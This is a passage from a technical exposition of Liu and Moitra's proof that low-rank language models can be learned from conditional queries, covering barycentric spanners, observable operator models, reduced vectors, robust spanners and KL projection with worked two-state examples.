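With S = 20, n = 1,000 and a ratio σ₁/σ_S of one million, this comes to fewer than 500 swaps. The bound grows only logarithmically as σ_S shrinks, which matters because a table with nearly parallel rows can have a very small σ_S.

Suppose the algorithm starts with ab and bb in the two-state model. Both coefficients in the equation for aa are larger than 2 in absolute value, so the algorithm may replace either row with the row for aa. Replacing ab gives aa and bb, the best pair. Replacing bb gives aa and ab, whose volume is 0.383, and the row for bb is then −0.25 · row(aa) + 1.25 · row(ab). The algorithm stops there, although a better pair exists. This does little harm, since errors in the stored rows can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 for any prefix in the table.

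Any limit above 1 would work in place of 2, but a stricter limit can require more swaps. *Volumetric Spanners* (2013) restates a bound by Awerbuch and Kleinberg for coefficients of size at most C. Their method needs on the order of S² · log_C(S) calls to a subroutine that maximizes any given linear function over the collection. This bound is about 70 times larger for C = 1.01 than for C = 2. Each coefficient is a linear function of the row, so two calls find its highest and lowest values over the whole collection without going through the rows one by one. However, a language model has O^t prefixes of length t, and conditional queries don't provide a way to search them all.

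Storing more rows could make the coefficients smaller. Bhaskara and colleagues use a similar swap procedure to find at most 3S vectors that express every other vector with coefficients whose squares add up to at most 1. The absolute values then add up to at most √(3S), which is about 17 when S = 100, compared with a limit of 200 for a (2, 0)-spanner of 100 rows. Liu and Moitra don't need this improvement for their theorem, because a factor of S in the error only changes the exponents in a polynomial bound.

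### Generating text with the spanning prefixes

For each length t, a spanner gives the copier at most S spanning prefixes, and every other prefix of that length has its own coefficients. Storing coefficients for all O^t prefixes would be as infeasible as storing the table, so the copier keeps only the coefficients of the text written so far and updates them after each new token, as Moitra describes in his lecture slides.

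The update is possible because the tables for successive lengths overlap. In the two-state model, the continuations of aa that begin with a have probabilities 0.534 and 0.191, which add up to 0.725. Dividing both by 0.725 gives 0.737 and 0.263, which is the row for aaa in the next table. So once the copier knows the rows of the spanning prefixes of length t, it also knows the rows of all their one-token extensions. It needs to store only two kinds of numbers:

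- the next-token probabilities Pr[o | h] after every spanning prefix h
- the change of basis, which expresses the row of each extension ho as a combination of the rows of the spanning prefixes of length t + 1

Here o is a single token, and ho is the prefix h followed by o. There are at most S × O such extensions at each length, so the copier can solve for all their coefficients in advance.

Suppose the copy has written a text x of length t, and let α_h be the current coefficient of each spanning prefix h. To write the next token, the copy does the following:

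1. Compute the probability of each token as Pr[o | x] = Σ_h α_h · Pr[o | h].
2. Sample a token o from these probabilities.
3. Replace each coefficient α_h with α_h · Pr[o | h] / Pr[o | x]. The new numbers are the coefficients of the extensions ho.
4. Use the change of basis to turn them into coefficients of the spanning prefixes of length t + 1.

The third step is Bayes' rule. For any continuation f of the longer text xo,

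Pr[f | xo] = Pr[of | x] / Pr[o | x] = Σ_h α_h · (Pr[o | h] / Pr[o | x]) · Pr[f | ho]

If the coefficients are all positive, they behave like probabilities. The copy acts as if the text so far had been either aa or bb, and each new token makes one of them more plausible. If some are negative, they can't be interpreted as probabilities, but the algebra still holds.

Suppose the copy of the two-state model has written ba. Its coefficients are 0.604 for aa and 0.396 for bb. The stored probabilities that a comes next are 0.725 after aa and 0.439 after bb, so

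Pr[a | ba] = 0.604 × 0.725 + 0.396 × 0.439 = 0.612

If the copy samples a, reweighting gives the extension aaa a weight of 0.604 × 0.725/0.612 = 0.716 and the extension bba a weight of 0.396 × 0.439/0.612 = 0.284. The first weight rises because a is more likely after aa than after bb.

Let aaa and bbb be the spanning prefixes of length three. The change of basis leaves aaa as it is and expresses the other extension as

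row(bba) = 0.516 · row(aaa) + 0.484 · row(bbb)

The new coefficient of aaa is therefore 0.716 + 0.284 × 0.516 = 0.863, and that of bbb is 0.284 × 0.484 = 0.137. The stored probability that the next token is a is 0.737 after aaa and 0.435 after bbb. Weighting these by the coefficients gives a probability of 0.695 that the fourth token is a. Calculating it from the hidden states, which the copy does not use, gives the same answer.

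If the copy had sampled b after ba, the same steps would have given coefficients of 0.110 for aaa and 0.890 for bbb.

With exact numbers, this can continue for any length without the coefficients growing. The rows of the spanning prefixes are linearly independent, so each text has only one set of coefficients, and the spanner guarantees that they are at most C in absolute value. Rounding or sampling errors break this argument, and their effects can then compound from token to token.

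### The size of the description

A low-rank model has a polynomial-size description because successive tables overlap, which lets the copy compute the coefficients of any prefix as needed. Moitra notes that it isn't obvious at first whether such a description exists. Low rank in a single table would not provide one, because even when the table is factored into two thinner ones, the first has a row for every prefix and the second has a column for every continuation.

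Kakade and colleagues package the stored numbers as one matrix for each token and each length. To build the matrix for token o at length t, take the change-of-basis coefficients of each extension ho as a column and multiply them by Pr[o | h]. For token a at length two, the two-state model gives

```
          from aa   from bb
to aaa  |  0.725     0.226  |
to bbb  |  0         0.212  |
```

Multiplying this matrix by the coefficients of ba, 0.604 and 0.396, gives 0.528 and 0.084. Their sum, 0.612, is the probability of a, and dividing both by that sum gives the new coefficients, 0.863 and 0.137. So a single multiplication yields both the probability and the update. If the copy skips the divisions and multiplies the matrices for all T tokens in order, it gets the probability of the entire string, which is about 0.079 for baaa. The copy can therefore assign a probability to any string as well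 as write new ones.

There are O × T matrices, each with at most S² entries, so at most O · T · S² numbers describe the model exactly. The two-state model with strings of 100 tokens needs at most 800 numbers, while there are about 10^30 possible strings. A more realistic model, with an alphabet of 50,000 tokens, strings of 1,000 tokens and a rank of 100, would need up to 5 × 10^11 numbers. That is far fewer than the 10^4,699 possible strings, but comparable to the number of weights in a very large neural network.

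### Observable operator models

Kakade and colleagues credit this representation to Herbert Jaeger. Jaeger (2000), in *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series*, starts from hidden Markov models and assigns a matrix to each token. In the two-state model, the matrix for a combines the probability of emitting a with the probability of each move between states:

```
                from state 1   from state 2
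to state 1   |     0.72           0.06   |
to state 2   |     0.18           0.24   |
```

Applying the matrix for a to the starting probabilities (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.39, 0.21). The sum, 0.6, is the probability that the first token is a, and dividing 0.39 by 0.6 gives 0.65, the updated probability of state 1. Jaeger calls such matrices observable operators because each observed token is the operation that changes the state. *Modeling stochastic systems with Observable Operator Models*, a web page about this line of research, dates the first report on them to 1997.

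Jaeger then drops the requirement that the entries be non-negative, and shows that operators exist for any process whose continuation distributions span a finite-dimensional space. If g_h is the distribution of continuations after the prefix h, the operator for token o turns g_h into Pr[o | h] · g_ho. Jaeger proves that this rule is linear, so an operator that satisfies it for a few spanning prefixes satisfies it for every prefix. The smallest possible matrix size is the dimension of the space, which plays the role of the rank. Jaeger uses the same operators at every step, whereas Kakade and colleagues use new ones at each length because their spanning prefixes change.

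Jaeger also shows that two sets of operators of the smallest size describe the same process exactly when a change of coordinates turns one into the other while preserving the sums of the coefficients. The coordinates can be based on hidden states or on spanning prefixes, and the copier can use the prefixes without discovering the hidden states.

Dropping the sign requirement adds processes that no hidden Markov model can generate. Jaeger's example, the "probability clock", has dimension 3 and emits only a and b. Each b resets the clock, and each a rotates part of its state by one radian. Using Jaeger's matrices, the probability of another a is 0.55 just after a reset, falls to 0.31 after two a's, and climbs to 0.79 after five. The cycle repeats about every 6.3 tokens while no b appears. A hidden Markov model would need finitely many corner points whose averages cover every state the process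 can reach, and each update would have to keep the state within the shape they form. One radian is not a rational fraction of a full turn, so repeated rotations never return to the starting angle, and no shape with finitely many corners meets both conditions. With rational fractions instead, Jaeger gets processes of dimension 3 that a hidden Markov model can generate, but the number of states it needs can be made arbitrarily large.

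The 2000 paper also includes a learning algorithm, which estimates the operators by counting short sequences in one long observed text. The user chooses which groups of sequences to count. Counting short sequences can't solve noisy parity when the secret positions are far apart. Kakade and colleagues kept Jaeger's representation but used conditional queries to estimate it. Liu and Moitra added the requirement that the stored prefixes form a barycentric spanner.

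By definition, an observable operator model must also assign every string a non-negative probability. Matrices built from a real language model's exact probabilities always do this, but matrices estimated from samples may not, and Jaeger had no general way to check whether a given set of matrices does.

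## Constructive proof, part two: finding the spanning prefixes from samples

The idealised copy in part one uses exact probabilities, but a real copier has only sampled text. Liu and Moitra therefore introduce a second distribution that is close to the target and whose probabilities the copier can compute exactly. They then sample both rows and columns of its enormous prefix-continuation matrices, and pick the spanning prefixes from the resulting smaller matrices.

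### A stand-in for the target

To estimate the next-token probabilities after a prefix, the copier submits that prefix many times and counts how often each token comes first in the answers. In the two-state model of part one, the token a has probability 0.725 after the prefix aa, and 10,000 queries usually give an estimate within one percentage point of this value. No step of the algorithm uses more than the first token of an answer, so queries that returned a single token would work just as well.

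The probability of a longer continuation is a product of next-token probabilities, so the copier can multiply its estimates. It keeps them in a tree. The root is the empty prefix, every node is a prefix, and each node has O branches, one for each possible next token. When the copier first needs the next-token probabilities at a node, it estimates them, writes them on the branches and never estimates them again. It then has two operations:

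- To compute the probability of a continuation, it walks along the path from the prefix and multiplies the numbers on the branches.
- To draw a continuation, it starts at the prefix and follows branches at random, according to the recorded probabilities.

The whole tree has O^T leaves, but the copier builds only the parts it visits. It visits at most N × T nodes to answer N requests.

The answers all describe one fixed distribution, the stand-in distribution, even though the copier never builds most of the tree. The estimate at each node depends only on fresh samples taken at that node, so it makes no statistical difference whether the copier collects all the samples in advance or only as it needs them. The copier can compute the stand-in distribution's probabilities exactly, because the recorded estimates define it.

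Liu and Moitra use a condition called conditional closeness to measure how well the stand-in matches the target. Two distributions are ε-conditionally close if, after every prefix, their next-token distributions are within ε of each other in total variation distance. The condition covers even prefixes that the target would never generate, which matters later because the algorithm stores some very unusual prefixes.

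Conditional closeness also bounds how much the models' distributions over whole continuations differ. When both models continue the same prefix, we can coordinate their random choices so that they pick the same token as often as possible. At each token, if they have agreed so far, they pick different tokens with probability at most ε, so the probability that they differ anywhere in the remaining T − t tokens is at most (T − t)ε. With ε = 0.0001 and strings of 100 tokens, every row of the stand-in's table is within 0.01 of the matching row of the target's.

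### Why the copier stores its estimates

The estimates must be consistent with each other as well as accurate, because the next step of the algorithm draws continuations at random and divides by their probabilities. This works only if each divisor matches how often the algorithm draws that continuation.

Suppose a token has probability 0.001 and the copier estimates it at 0.0005, a negligible error in total variation distance. If the copier drew continuations from the target and divided by its own estimates, every continuation containing this token would count double, and one containing ten such tokens would count about a thousand times too much. When the copier draws from the stand-in instead, the token turns up with probability exactly 0.0005, so the division is correct. The copier's calculations about the stand-in are therefore exact, even though the stand-in differs slightly from the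 target.

Kakade and colleagues drew their continuations from the target, so their algorithm has to leave out those that contain very unlikely tokens, while Liu and Moitra can keep every continuation.

Fresh estimates would be inconsistent even without rare tokens. If each next-token estimate were typically off by 2% of its value, two separate estimates of the probability of the same 50-token continuation would typically differ by about 20%. Stored estimates also preserve the overlap between successive tables. For any text x, next token o and continuation f, the stand-in satisfies Pr[of | x] = Pr[o | x] · Pr[f | xo] exactly, and the copy's updates depend on this identity. Golowich and colleagues work with slightly inaccurate logits and need a different kind of consistency. Their full proof assumes that the answers the copier receives during a run are consistent with low-rank matrices.

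The stand-in is close to the target but still depends on it. Whenever the copier uses the stand-in to generate a new text, the path soon reaches nodes the copier has never visited, and each of those requires more queries. The finished copy must generate any number of texts without further access to the target, so the copier uses the stand-in only as a source of exact numbers while building the copy.

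### Short vectors in place of exponentially long rows

Each row of the table for length t has O^(T−t) entries, far too many to write down. But to find a spanner, the copier only needs to estimate the L1 distance between one row and a weighted sum of others, which is the L1 norm of a combination of rows.

Take m prefixes of length t, and let d(f) be the average of Pr[f | h] over all of them, with probabilities under the stand-in. For any coefficients c_h,

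‖Σ_h c_h · Pr[· | h]‖₁ = Σ_f |Σ_h c_h · Pr[f | h]| = Σ_f d(f) · |Σ_h c_h · Pr[f | h]| / d(f)

The last expression is the average of |Σ_h c_h · Pr[f | h]| / d(f) when f is drawn from d. The copier can therefore estimate it by drawing M continuations f₁, …, f_M from d and averaging this ratio over them. To draw from d, it samples an equal number of continuations from each of the m prefixes.

The reduced vector of a prefix h packages this calculation in M numbers:

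v_h = ( Pr[f₁ | h] / (M · d(f₁)), …, Pr[f_M | h] / (M · d(f_M)) )

If the copier combines the reduced vectors with coefficients c_h and adds up the absolute values of the entries, it gets exactly the sample mean described above. So for any coefficients, the expected L1 norm of the combined reduced vectors equals the L1 norm of the same combination of full rows.

Take two rows with four possible continuations:

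| Continuation | Row 1 | Row 2 | Average d(f) | Row 1 ÷ d(f) | Row 2 ÷ d(f) | Absolute difference of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| f₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f₃ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f₄ | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.5 |

The L1 distance between the rows is 0.6 + 0 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.2. A continuation drawn from the average is f₁ or f₄ with probability 0.8, so the expected value of the last column is also 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The estimate is typically off by about 0.06 with 100 sampled continuations and by about 0.006 with 10,000.

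The method is hardly needed for four continuations, but it works equally well for 10^30. In noisy parity with noise 0.1, two prefixes of opposite running parity have ratios of 1.8 and 0.2 at every continuation, though which prefix has the higher ratio varies. Each sampled continuation contributes |1.8 − 0.2| = 1.6, which is exactly the L1 distance between the two rows. If the probabilities are exact, a single sample is enough to find this distance, however small the probabilities are.

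### Why the copier samples from the average

The expectation formula holds for any sampling distribution that covers all the relevant continuations, but most choices would give highly variable estimates. For example, if the target always outputs one of 1,000 fixed strings of 100 binary tokens, a copier that drew continuations uniformly would get one of those strings about once in 10^27 attempts. Drawing only from the first row would also be unreliable. In the table above, it would give row 2 a ratio of 7 at f₄, and the copier would never draw a continuation that often follows the second prefix but never follows the first.

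The average avoids both problems. d(f) includes 1/m of each row's probability Pr[f | h], so it is at least Pr[f | h]/m and no ratio can exceed m. If every coefficient has absolute value at most r, no term in the sample mean exceeds r × m. Means of bounded terms converge quickly, by the same kind of inequality that limited the errors of the majority votes in noisy parity. The number of samples needed depends on the number of rows, the coefficients and the required accuracy, but not on the number of possible continuations.

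One set of samples also has to work for every combination at once, because the copier chooses the coefficients after seeing the reduced vectors. Otherwise, a combination could look small in the sample by chance when the true combination of rows is large. Liu and Moitra rule this out with a fine grid over the possible coefficients. The sample is so unlikely to fail at any one grid point that it probably works at all of them, and every other combination is close to a grid point. A spanner expresses each row in terms of at most S others, so the grid only has to cover combinations of a limited number of rows, which keeps it small.

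Liu and Moitra's norm-preservation lemma guarantees that, with high probability, every such combination of reduced vectors has an L1 norm within a chosen error γ of the true one. The same vectors also preserve KL divergences, which the sampling program will need.

### A spanner from a random sample of prefixes

Even with shorter rows, the matrix still has O^t of them. The copier therefore draws a polynomial number of random prefixes from the stand-in and searches them for spanning prefixes. It can't expect to represent every prefix this way, because a very unlikely one may behave unlike any in the sample, so Liu and Moitra relax the definition of a spanner. A set of rows is a (1 − p, C, γ)-spanner for a distribution over rows if, with probability at least 1 − p, a row drawn from that distribution is within L1 distance γ of a linear combination of rows in the set with coefficients between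 −C and C.

By their lemma on these distributional spanners, a large enough random sample of rows from an S-dimensional space very probably contains S rows that form a (1 − p, 1, 0)-spanner. The required sample size is polynomial in S and 1/p.

The proof resembles the standard argument that a simple rule which fits a large sample will also fit new data. Any S rows define a slanted box, the set of their linear combinations with coefficients between −1 and 1. Part one showed that every finite collection of rows contains a barycentric spanner, so some S of the sampled rows define a box that contains the whole sample. If the rows of a substantial share of prefixes, by probability, lay outside that box, the sample would almost certainly have included some of them.

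At rank 2, suppose a pair's box leaves out 2% of the prefixes by probability. The other 998 prefixes in a sample of 1,000 all land inside it with probability 0.98^998, or about 2 × 10^−9. The sample has about 500,000 pairs, so the chance that any pair's box contains the whole sample but leaves out 2% or more of the prefixes is below 0.1%. A higher rank means many more boxes to rule out, so at rank 20 the same calculation guarantees only about 90% coverage from 1,000 prefixes.

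A prefix that the sample misses isn't necessarily lost. If a sample from the two-state model happened to miss aa, the copier might store ba and bb, and then

row(aa) = 1.66 · row(ba) − 0.66 · row(bb)

The coefficients are a little larger than they would have been, but the representation is still exact.

The copier does miss other rare prefixes. Consider a model that writes 0s and 1s by flipping a fair coin, except that at each step after the first it writes "?" with some tiny probability q. After a "?", it repeats the first token until the end. If q is so small that no sampled string contains a "?", prefixes that start with 0 look the same as prefixes that start with 1, and the copier may keep only one that starts with 0. The copy will then follow every "?" with 0s, which is wrong half the time. But a string contains a "?" with probability less than Tq, so the mistake adds less than Tq to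 the total variation distance.

Liu and Moitra handle all such failures this way. If the prefixes left uncovered at each length have total probability at most p, then a random string passes through an uncovered prefix at some length with probability at most T × p. They choose p small enough to keep this within the error that the theorem allows.

### Spanners for noisy vectors

The target's rows lie in an S-dimensional space, but the stand-in's rows don't quite. Every node of the tree has its own estimation errors, so the stand-in's tables usually have the highest rank their size allows. If the copier ran the swap algorithm from part one directly on the reduced vectors, the algorithm would treat these errors as structure.

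Suppose all the prefixes have the same true row, (0.5, 0.5), so one stored row should be enough. The estimated rows for three of them are (0.500, 0.500), (0.501, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.501). These have rank 2, and the swap algorithm would store the second and third. A further prefix with the estimated row (0.503, 0.497) would get coefficients of 2 and −1, although it differs from the others only by noise. With thousands of noisy vectors, the algorithm could store thousands of prefixes.

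Liu and Moitra's robust spanner algorithm removes the noise first. It assumes that every vector lies within some small distance τ of an S-dimensional subspace, which the copier doesn't need to know. For n vectors, the steps are as follows:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of the matrix whose columns are the vectors. This gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how far the vectors extend in that direction overall.
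2. Drop every direction whose singular value is at most τ√n.
3. Write each vector as a short list of coordinates in the remaining directions.
4. Run the swap algorithm on these lists, and return the prefixes that it selects.

The three vectors in the example have singular values of about 1.22 and 0.002. With τ = 0.002 the threshold is about 0.0035, so the algorithm drops the second direction and stores one prefix. The row (0.503, 0.497) then gets a coefficient close to 1, and the remaining error is no larger than the noise.

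Step 2 keeps at most S directions. If every vector is within τ of an S-dimensional subspace, the squared distances add up to at most nτ², so all the singular values after the first S are at most τ√n. The threshold also keeps the swap algorithm fast, because the number of swaps depends on the logarithm of the smallest singular value and step 2 has removed the tiny ones.

The selected prefixes represent the original vectors well because the dropped directions contribute little to any of them. Each vector is a combination of the selected ones, with coefficients at most 2 in absolute value, plus an error from the dropped directions. Liu and Moitra bound the L1 norm of this error by 3τS√(nM), where M is the length of the vectors.

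### How accurate the estimates have to be

Because of the factor √(nM), τ must be very small. With 1,000 vectors of length one million and S = 20, an error of 0.01 requires a τ of about 5 × 10^−9. The copier can achieve this because n and M don't depend on how accurately it estimates next-token probabilities. It first chooses the error γ allowed in the spanner, then the numbers of prefixes and continuations to sample, and finally an estimation error ε small enough for vectors of that size. So ε has to be much smaller than γ, and γ much smaller than the target accuracy η.

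Liu and Moitra still have to show that a small ε leads to a small τ. The reduced vectors would lie in an S-dimensional space if their numerators used the target's exact probabilities. The actual vectors differ from these by the stand-in's error at each sampled continuation, divided by M · d(f). This quotient could be large when d(f) is tiny, but that is unlikely for a sampled continuation.

Suppose the target's row and the stand-in's row for one prefix are within L1 distance 10^−8, and the copier draws a continuation from some row in the pool. Call a continuation bad if the stand-in's error on it exceeds 10^−4 times the continuation's probability under that pool row. If the bad continuations had a total probability above 10^−4 under the pool row, their errors would add up to more than 10^−8. So the copier draws a bad continuation with probability at most 10^−4. Liu and Moitra make ε even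 smaller so that the copier probably never draws one, however many samples it takes.

### Low fidelity

Kakade and colleagues also divided by the average d(f), so the copier can estimate the number their equations use for a pair of prefixes by multiplying the inner product of the two reduced vectors by M. The weak directions that made the 2023 equations unstable are the ones with small singular values here.

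Kakade and colleagues' error analysis needs accurate weights in every direction, whereas Liu and Moitra need only weights of bounded size whose combination is close to the right row. In the earlier example with stored rows (0.50, 0.50) and (0.51, 0.49), a small error changed the weights from ½ and ½ to −½ and 1½. The combined row changed only from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.515, 0.485), an L1 distance of 0.02, so both sets of weights are acceptable for Liu and Moitra's method.

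Noisy parity with α = ½ − 2^−T has exponentially low fidelity, but the robust spanner handles it easily. For strings of 100 tokens, the rows for even and odd running parity are about 3 × 10^−30 apart in L1 distance. The algorithm drops the direction that separates them and stores one prefix of each length, so the copy effectively generates each token as a fair coin flip.

The robust spanner alone doesn't remove the need for high fidelity. Kakade and colleagues could already find suitable prefixes without it. They needed high fidelity only to control how errors build up along a string, because they didn't know whether a model stripped of its weak directions is still low rank. Liu and Moitra leave that question open. They choose which directions to drop separately at each length, and their proof doesn't require the simplified tables to fit together into a single low-rank model. Each change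 of basis still introduces a small error, and these errors could compound over T tokens. The KL projection in part three prevents this, so the theorem needs both the spanner and the projection to cover low-fidelity models.

### The learning loop

The full algorithm builds the spanning prefixes one length at a time. It starts with the empty string as the only spanning prefix of length zero. Then, for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1, the copier does the following:

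1. Read the next-token probabilities after each spanning prefix of length t from the stand-in, and store them.
2. Form every one-token extension of those prefixes, which gives at most S × O strings of length t + 1.
3. Draw a polynomial number of random prefixes of length t + 1 from the stand-in, and add them to the extensions to form a pool.
4. Sample continuations of every prefix in the pool, and compute a reduced vector for each prefix.
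5. Run the robust spanner algorithm on these vectors. The prefixes that it selects, at most S of them, are the spanning prefixes of length t + 1.
6. Sample a fresh set of continuations from the new spanning prefixes and the extensions, and compute and store new reduced vectors for these prefixes only.

The pool includes the extensions of the old spanning prefixes because each time the copy writes a token, it has to rewrite a combination of those extensions in terms of the new spanning prefixes. Random sampling may miss the extensions, since the swap algorithm chooses rows that enclose a large volume and so tends to pick unusual prefixes. If the target writes a spanning prefix once in 1,000 strings and follows it with a particular token 1% of the time, that extension appears once in 100,000 strings. Putting it in the pool ensures that it gets a good representation, because the robust spanner's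 guarantee covers every vector the algorithm receives.

With exact arithmetic, the extensions alone would span the next table. By part one, the row of any longer text xo is a combination of the rows of the extensions ho, with coefficients α_h · Pr[o | h] / Pr[o | x]. But these coefficients can be very large, because if some α_h are negative, the terms that sum to Pr[o | x] can nearly cancel, which makes the divisor small. The random prefixes ensure that the spanner represents typical texts at every length with coefficients of bounded size.

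In the two-state model, the empty string's extensions are a and b, so the first pool contains every prefix of length one. The rows of a and b are clearly different, so the copier keeps both. Their extensions aa, ab, ba and bb are all the prefixes of length two, and the robust spanner selects a pair such as aa and bb. With that pair, the extensions of length three are aaa, aab, bba and bbb, and the pool contains the other four prefixes only if the copier draws them.

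This loop goes through the lengths once. It uses random prefixes, whereas L\* and the exact-probability algorithm of 2023 search for counterexamples, which are strings on which the current guess fails.

Step 6 draws new continuations because the proof assumes the spanning prefixes are fixed before the copier samples the continuations for the stored vectors. The sample in step 4 doesn't meet this assumption, because the choice of spanning prefixes depends on it. The new average also covers fewer prefixes, since the copier no longer needs the random ones the algorithm didn't select.

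Liu and Moitra prove that, with high probability, the following holds at every length:

- There are at most S spanning prefixes.
- Every extension of an old spanning prefix has a row within L1 distance Sγ of a combination of the new ones, with coefficients of at most 2 in absolute value.
- With probability at least 1 − γ, a random prefix has a row within 2Sγ of such a combination, with coefficients of at most 2S in absolute value.

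The limit is 2S because the proof goes through an intermediate set. The distributional spanner lemma guarantees that the pool contains S prefixes that represent almost every other prefix with coefficients of at most 1, but it doesn't identify them. The prefixes that the copier selects represent each of those S with coefficients of at most 2. Substituting the second representation into the first makes each coefficient a sum of S terms of at most 2 each.

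### What the copier stores

At the end of the loop, the copier can discard the tree of estimates and stop querying the target. For each length, the description of the copy consists of:

- the spanning prefixes, at most S strings
- a table of next-token probabilities after each spanning prefix, with at most S × O entries
- a reduced vector for each spanning prefix and for each one-token extension of the spanning prefixes one token shorter, at most S × (O + 1) vectors in all
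- the list of sampled continuations that correspond to the entries of those vectors
- a vector of scale factors, 1/(M · d(f)) for each sampled continuation f.

The sampling program calculates with the next-token probabilities, the reduced vectors and the scale factors, and uses the strings only as labels. The scale factors record how much each probability was magnified in the reduced vectors, and the program needs them to set a lower limit on the probabilities whose logarithms it takes.

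The idealised copy in part one also stored the change-of-basis coefficients. The copier could compute approximate ones in advance from the reduced vectors, but Liu and Moitra leave them out of the description. The sampling program instead computes a new change of basis each time it writes a token, using the coefficients of the text written so far.

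## Constructive proof, part three: a KL projection at every token

The copy generates text from its stored description much as in part one. After each token, it reweights its coefficients to get a combination of one-token extensions, then rewrites that combination in terms of the spanning prefixes one token longer. Errors can multiply in the rewriting, and Liu and Moitra control them by solving an optimisation problem after every token.

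### How errors multiply

A fixed change of basis, as in part one, is the simplest way to rewrite the combination. When the copier works from samples, the equation for each extension has a small L1 error, and its coefficients can be as large as 2.

The copy multiplies each equation by the extension's current coefficient. If the coefficient is 50, the error in the copy's row is 50 times the error in the equation. Each new coefficient is a sum of up to S terms, each up to twice as large as an old coefficient, so the largest coefficient can grow by a factor of 2S per token, even before the effect of the reweighting.

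Even if the coefficients only double at each token, after 30 tokens they have grown by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion. To compensate with better estimates, the copier would need about 10^18 times as many queries, because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries.

Liu and Moitra don't give an example of a low-rank model where this happens. But nothing in the fixed method prevents it, so the bound on the error grows exponentially with T. Golowich and colleagues have the same problem when they combine logits. The best bound they can prove for a fixed change of basis allows the coefficients to grow at every token by a factor proportional to the number of stored prefixes.

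### Projecting in L1 distance

Part two showed that almost every prefix has a good representation with coefficients of at most 2S, so it may be possible to replace the copy's large coefficients with small ones. But simply cutting them off at a limit doesn't work. In part one, for example, the row for aa was 5.03 · row(ab) − 4.03 · row(bb). Cutting both coefficients to a size of 2 gives 2 · row(ab) − 2 · row(bb), whose entries add up to zero.

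A better idea is to look for the nearest row that bounded coefficients can produce. Let w be the combination the copy has computed, z the true row of the new text, and K the set of all rows that bounded coefficients can produce. K is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The copy has access to w and K, but all it can use about z is that z lies in K, up to a small error.

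Suppose the copy picks the point z′ in K with the smallest L1 distance to w. Since z is also in K, z′ is at least as close to w as z is. The triangle inequality then gives

‖z′ − z‖₁ ≤ ‖z′ − w‖₁ + ‖w − z‖₁ ≤ 2 · ‖w − z‖₁

So the projection may double the error, as in this example with four continuations:

```
w  = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)    the copy's estimate
z  = (0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25)    the truth
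z′ = (0.25, 0.25, 0.35, 0.15)    another allowed row
```

Let K be the segment from z to z′. Every point on it is at L1 distance 0.2 from w, so the projection may return z′, which is 0.4 from the truth. A tie-breaking rule wouldn't solve the problem, because if the far end of the segment were (0.25, 0.25, 0.349, 0.151), that end would be the only nearest point and the error would still rise from 0.2 to 0.398. Moitra notes in his slides that the factor of 2 is tight. Doubling at every token could again make the error grow a billionfold over 30 tokens.

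Euclidean projection avoids the doubling, because projecting onto a convex set never increases the Euclidean distance to any point of the set. But Euclidean distance is a poor measure of how much distributions over so many continuations differ. If two distributions are uniform over opposite halves of a set of 10^30 strings, their L1 distance is as large as possible, yet their Euclidean distance is only 2 × 10^−15.

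### Projecting in KL divergence

Liu and Moitra use KL divergence instead. The KL projection of w onto K is the point z\* in K that minimises KL(z\*‖w). For every point z in K,

KL(z‖z\*) ≤ KL(z‖w)

The projection is therefore at least as close to every member of the set as w is. This includes the true row, although it is not known which member that is.

The proof uses the fact that no small step from z\* within K can reduce the divergence from w. Because K is convex, the copy could move from z\* a little way towards any z in K. The derivative of KL(x‖w) with respect to the entry x_j is log(x_j/w_j) + 1, so

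Σ_j (z_j − z\*_j) · (log(z\*_j/w_j) + 1) ≥ 0

The 1s contribute nothing, because the entries of z and z\* both add up to 1. Rearranging the rest gives

Σ_j z_j · log(z\*_j/w_j) ≥ Σ_j z\*_j · log(z\*_j/w_j) = KL(z\*‖w)

The left side equals KL(z‖w) − KL(z‖z\*), since the log z_j terms cancel. Therefore

KL(z‖w) ≥ KL(z‖z\*) + KL(z\*‖w)

KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term gives the fact that Liu and Moitra need.

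In the example, the KL projection of w is the midpoint of the segment, (0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20). The projection reduces the divergence from z by 0.020, from about 0.041 to 0.021, and this reduction equals the divergence between the midpoint and w. The L1 distance from z stays at 0.2.

The full inequality is known as the Pythagorean inequality because KL divergence behaves here like a squared distance. *A geometric characterisation of sensitivity analysis in monomial models* (2019) states it for any closed convex set of distributions, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) calls it standard and credits a 2004 work by Csiszár and Shields. Few other measures of the difference between distributions satisfy such an inequality. According to *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012), the other members of the Rényi family, to which KL divergence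 belongs, do so only with a different notion of convexity.

### Writing a token

The sampling program starts with the empty string and gives it a coefficient of 1. Suppose it has written t tokens and its current coefficients are α_h. It then follows the procedure from part one, with rounding added in step 2 and a projection in place of the fixed change of basis in step 5:

1. Compute a provisional probability r_o = Σ_h α_h · Pr[o | h] for every token o, using the stored next-token probabilities.
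2. Raise any r_o below a tiny threshold to that threshold, and divide all the values by their sum. Call the results p_o.
3. Draw a token o with probability p_o and add it to the text.
4. Compute the reweighted coefficients ν_h = α_h · Pr[o | h] / p_o, and combine the reduced vectors of the extensions into w = Σ_h ν_h · v_ho.
5. Find new coefficients, one for each spanning prefix of length t + 1, whose combination of reduced vectors has the smallest truncated KL divergence from w. Truncated KL is a version of KL divergence that tolerates zero and negative entries.
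6. Keep the new coefficients and return to step 1, until the text has T tokens.

The projection works on the reduced vectors from part two. The new coefficients have to satisfy three constraints:

- Each coefficient is between −3S and 3S.
- Every entry of the combined vector is at least c^(T−t) times the stored scale factor for that entry, where c is a very small positive number.
- The entries of the combined vector add up to 1.

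The first constraint stops the coefficients from growing. It also limits the effect of small errors in the reduced vectors, which preserve L1 norms and divergences only for combinations with bounded coefficients. The other two constraints make the combined vector a probability distribution with no zero entries, as the projection argument requires. Under these constraints, the divergence is a convex function of the coefficients, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and standard methods can solve the problem efficiently.

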